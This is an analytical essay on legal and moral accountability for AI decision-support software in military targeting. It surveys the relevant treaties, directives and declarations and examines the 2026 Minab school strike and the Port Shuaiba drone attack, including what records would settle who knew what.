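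The usual answer is that a commander who adopts an AI recommendation is responsible for it, just as she is for a plan written by her staff. Annett and Giordano agree, recommending that responsibility for AI-influenced decisions stay with command authority and that military doctrine prevent faster decisions from obscuring who is responsible. This has a practical advantage, because a commander who expects to answer for a plan has a reason to demand records and to refuse software whose recommendations she can't question.

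The reply is less convincing when she had no real opportunity to do better. If her superiors demand a thousand decisions a day, give her the software and remove the people who used to check, blaming her for an unchecked item protects the superiors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb a crash.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "accountable" both for the person who must explain a decision and put things right, and for the person who is to blame. An armed force can give the first role to the commander in advance, which closes the accountability gap in that sense. But blame depends on what a person knew and could have done, so it can't be assigned in advance, and a gap in criminal liability remains. That gap is much older than AI, since any large organisation can cause a disaster through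 many small errors, none of them a crime. The best remedy is probably to extend the inquiry to the people who set the deadline, the staffing and the software's default settings, because they had more time to think than the officer who approved the plan.

### Rules for software that recommends but does not fire

Much of the international debate about military AI has been about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Several of the resulting rules do not cover software that only makes recommendations, but the general law of armed conflict still applies to the people who use it.

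The most important general rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. This duty is the same whether a person or a computer proposed the target. Britain and Japan are parties to the protocol. The United States and Iran signed it but have not ratified it, although the United States accepts that it must take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. A crew under missile attack has little time to verify a target, while a state choosing the first targets of a war it is about to start can usually take another day to check them.

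Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to review whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful. Software that schedules trucks is clearly none of these. Software that ranks targets might be a means or method, but states have not settled the question. Even if they agreed that it was, a single review before the software enters service would not catch a database that goes out of date three years later.

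The main American rule on autonomy is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, whose present structure dates from January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It counts weapons that find or prioritise targets for an operator as semi-autonomous, so it can cover software that does this as part of a weapon system. It does not cover a separate planning platform such as Maven, or a supply tool. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates chosen by people can comply fully, even if nobody checked their source.

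Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 covers planning software, since it started Agent Network, but it is mostly about speed. In it, Hegseth tells officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days. He treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. In Annett and Giordano's view, the department promotes AI at scale while its accountability mechanisms lag behind.

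Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09, and the next year's act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons. Neither requirement covers software that only makes recommendations. For fiscal 2026, according to Annett and Giordano, the armed services committees of both chambers proposed AI governance frameworks and teams to assess and oversee models. These proposals could matter more for planning software if the teams examine how headquarters use a model as well as the model itself.

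Britain's AI directive explicitly covers planning and logistics. Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 that call for closer review of higher-risk AI in the equipment it develops. They may not cover a planning tool that a headquarters buys ready-made. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for clear human responsibility and for AI that people can understand and trace.

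The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. It says decision-support software should help people make the judgements the law requires, not replace those judgements. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024 and another in 2025, which provided for further discussions in Geneva in 2026. A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), produced a declaration at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The declaration affirms human responsibility and encourages clear chains of command, but only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it, and the United States and China did not.

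| Rule or text | Status | Does it cover software that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Binding on parties, and largely on others as customary law | Yes, if its output contributes to an attack |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Binding on parties | Unsettled for targeting, no for ordinary supply tools |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon system |
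| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Binding within the Pentagon | Yes, mainly to speed up its use |
| US defence authorisation acts | Binding law | Partly, through reports and oversight |
| British AI directive | Binding within the ministry | Yes |
| Japanese guidelines, 2025 | Ministry guidance, not law | Mainly equipment under development |
| NATO principles | Voluntary | Yes |
| Red Cross positions | Recommendations | Yes |
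| UN resolutions, 2024 and 2025 | Voluntary | Yes |
| REAIM declaration, 2026 | Voluntary | Yes |

Apart from the British directive, the texts that deal most directly with decision support are voluntary. None of the binding international rules expressly requires a force to keep the discarded options or a record of what the commander saw.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's unreleased investigation and includes Bloomberg's interviews with unnamed officials who took part in it.

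Some of the facts do not depend on those officials. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military compound it had once belonged to. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and play markings. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that no other party to the war had Tomahawks, and an early American military review also found that US forces were probably responsible. The US government has still not publicly accepted responsibility.

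In September a United Nations fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). In the mission's view, the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the report is not legally binding (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

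According to Truthout, the finding of recklessness relies partly on statements in which President Trump and Hegseth dismissed practices for avoiding civilian harm. These statements are evidence of the two leaders' attitude, but they don't show what the officers who approved this target knew. The mission could not easily find that out because the United States did not respond to its requests.

Lawyers who write about the laws of war have also criticised the reasoning, including in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. One apparent difficulty is that the mission found the school was the intended point of impact but called the attack indiscriminate, a word that usually describes attacks without a specific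 target. A missile aimed precisely at a wrongly identified building looks more like a failure to verify the target. The state can be responsible for that failure even if no individual committed a war crime.

In *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examine whether the strike broke the law. They address American accountability separately in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. This separation makes sense because a breach by the state does not identify who is to blame. In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2026) argues that this body of law is not suited to giving the public the quick clarity it wants after civilians die. That seems right for Minab, where the attacker holds most of the evidence about what its officers knew and could have checked.

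### Did AI contribute?

The site was already misclassified when the software recommended it. The military's main intelligence database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not connected to that database. Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

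Maven was therefore part of the process, but nothing reported so far shows that AI chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, says that people kept the final authority. He may well be right, but witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

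The officials allege a more indirect contribution. In Bloomberg's report in the Los Angeles Times, they say some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If so, people may have skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it. Maven had also cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff could have used the time saved for checking, but the deadline made that less likely.

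Similar mistakes have happened without AI. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the CIA had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases used to check the target did not show that the embassy had moved there, and an intelligence officer's doubts did not stop the strike. Evidence that staff used Maven at Minab therefore does not by itself show that AI contributed. An inquiry would have to find that the software made staff less likely to catch the error, perhaps by moving the site up the target list or by leading somebody to skip a second check.

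The age of the imagery may not fully explain the strikes on the Iranian school. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown its walls and playground, which were visible in commercial images by 2018. Perhaps the military's images were older or less clear than reported, or somebody misread them. A warning about old data would help if the images were outdated, but it would not prevent a misreading.

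No specialist in civilian harm looked at the site either. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. Such a review had become routine but was not mandatory, and the officials do not know whether it would have raised doubts about the school. Cutting the teams was a policy choice that a criminal court would struggle to connect to one strike, so Hegseth is more likely to have to answer for it to Congress.

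Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users often come to understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The feature has reportedly caught some anomalies. This suggests that the Pentagon could have asked for such a check before the war, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, because a company can improve a product that met its specification.

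### Records that would settle it

Most of the open questions about Minab are about who saw what, and when. Ordinary records could answer many of them.

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Why was the site a target? | The target file and the intelligence behind it |
| Who knew that it was a school? | The analyst's 2019 note, with a log of who could open it and who did |
| What did the images show? | The images that staff used, with their dates |
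| Did the software raise the site's rank? | Maven's output, the data and settings behind it, and the version in use |
| Did anybody look again? | The times at which each reviewer opened and approved the file, with any comments |
| What did users expect of Maven? | The contract, training material and local procedures |
| Who set the pace? | Orders on targets and deadlines, and any objections to them |

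The target file matters because the public accounts differ. The UN mission describes intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the officials describe an old classification of the site as a military facility. These would require different checks, because a recent photograph would have exposed the mistake about the building, but a report of a person's location can go out of date within hours.

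Investigators could also rerun the software without the AI ranking to see whether the school still made the list for the first day. They would still need the original output, because a language model may answer the same request differently the second time. According to Summers, Maven was running Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, during the war. If staff asked Claude about the site, the file should include the question and the answer.

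President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. That is hard to accept if even half of these records exist. The more immediate question is whether anyone outside the Pentagon will see them. Cooper ordered the investigation, so the command that carried out the strike was at first investigating itself. The Pentagon later moved the inquiry to a higher level. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported in July that the military had delayed a related intelligence review.

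By October the officials were saying that the main report had been almost complete for months. Hegseth's advisers still planned to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House version of the new defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way, and it could delay the start of the 30 days by continuing to say so, which a fixed date would prevent.

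A foreign court is unlikely to obtain the records sooner. In *AI is shortening the “kill chain” in Iran war*, published by the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, the legal scholar Heidi Matthews points out that the International Criminal Court is not currently an option because neither country belongs to it. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by a special declaration, but that could also expose Iranian officials to prosecution. The same UN mission accused the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity in their crackdown on protesters.

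After the Belgrade bombing there was no trial, but the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid $28 million for the embassy and $4.5 million to the victims and their families. For something similar to happen after Minab, the American government would first have to accept that it was responsible.

### Port Shuaiba

The law of targeting protects civilians from an attacker, so it does not help soldiers whose own commanders failed to protect them, such as the six Americans killed by an Iranian drone at the Port Shuaiba headquarters in Kuwait. Their families can't sue the government either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that the government is not liable for injuries that arise from military service. Commanders can still be held accountable through military discipline and oversight by Congress.

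Neither has produced much so far. The Army finished its investigation in June 2026 but began briefing families only in mid-November, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Days before, a survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, had complained to the House and Senate armed services committees. He alleged that leaders had ignored warnings and that the headquarters had no dedicated protection against drones. He named two generals he held responsible, Clint Barnes and John Hinson.

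The generals' position shows how responsibility can shift up and down a chain of command. The Straits Times reports that they were carrying out orders from US Army Central and CENTCOM. Army Central also started the investigation, and its deputy commander led the briefings. More than 50 of the report's nearly 400 pages are fully redacted. Ramsbottom wants an outside investigation, which seems justified because the command that helped choose the site is also judging that choice.

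The evidence about the site also conflicts. Hinson told investigators that the site had adequate bunkers with upgraded doors and that the unit had rehearsed for air attacks. A soldier whose name the Army removed said under oath that his bunker had no doors and that troops were still filling sandbags on the day the war began. Photographs, work orders and delivery records could probably settle this within a day.

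To convict anyone of dereliction, prosecutors would have to identify a specific duty and the person who neglected it. The useful records would be the unit's request for more protection and the reply, the assessment that a commercial port would deter an attack, and the order to announce the "all clear". CBS News reports that soldiers had seen intelligence placing the site on an Iranian target list. If that intelligence also reached whoever wrote the assessment, they have to explain why it did not change their conclusion.

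There is no public evidence that AI helped choose the port. If planning software had ranked the port first among possible sites, the officers could have said they followed its recommendation, and investigators would have had to ask who left drone defences out of the criteria. But if the software had saved its inputs, investigators could also have seen whether anyone had recorded that the port lacked drone defences, and who approved the site afterwards.
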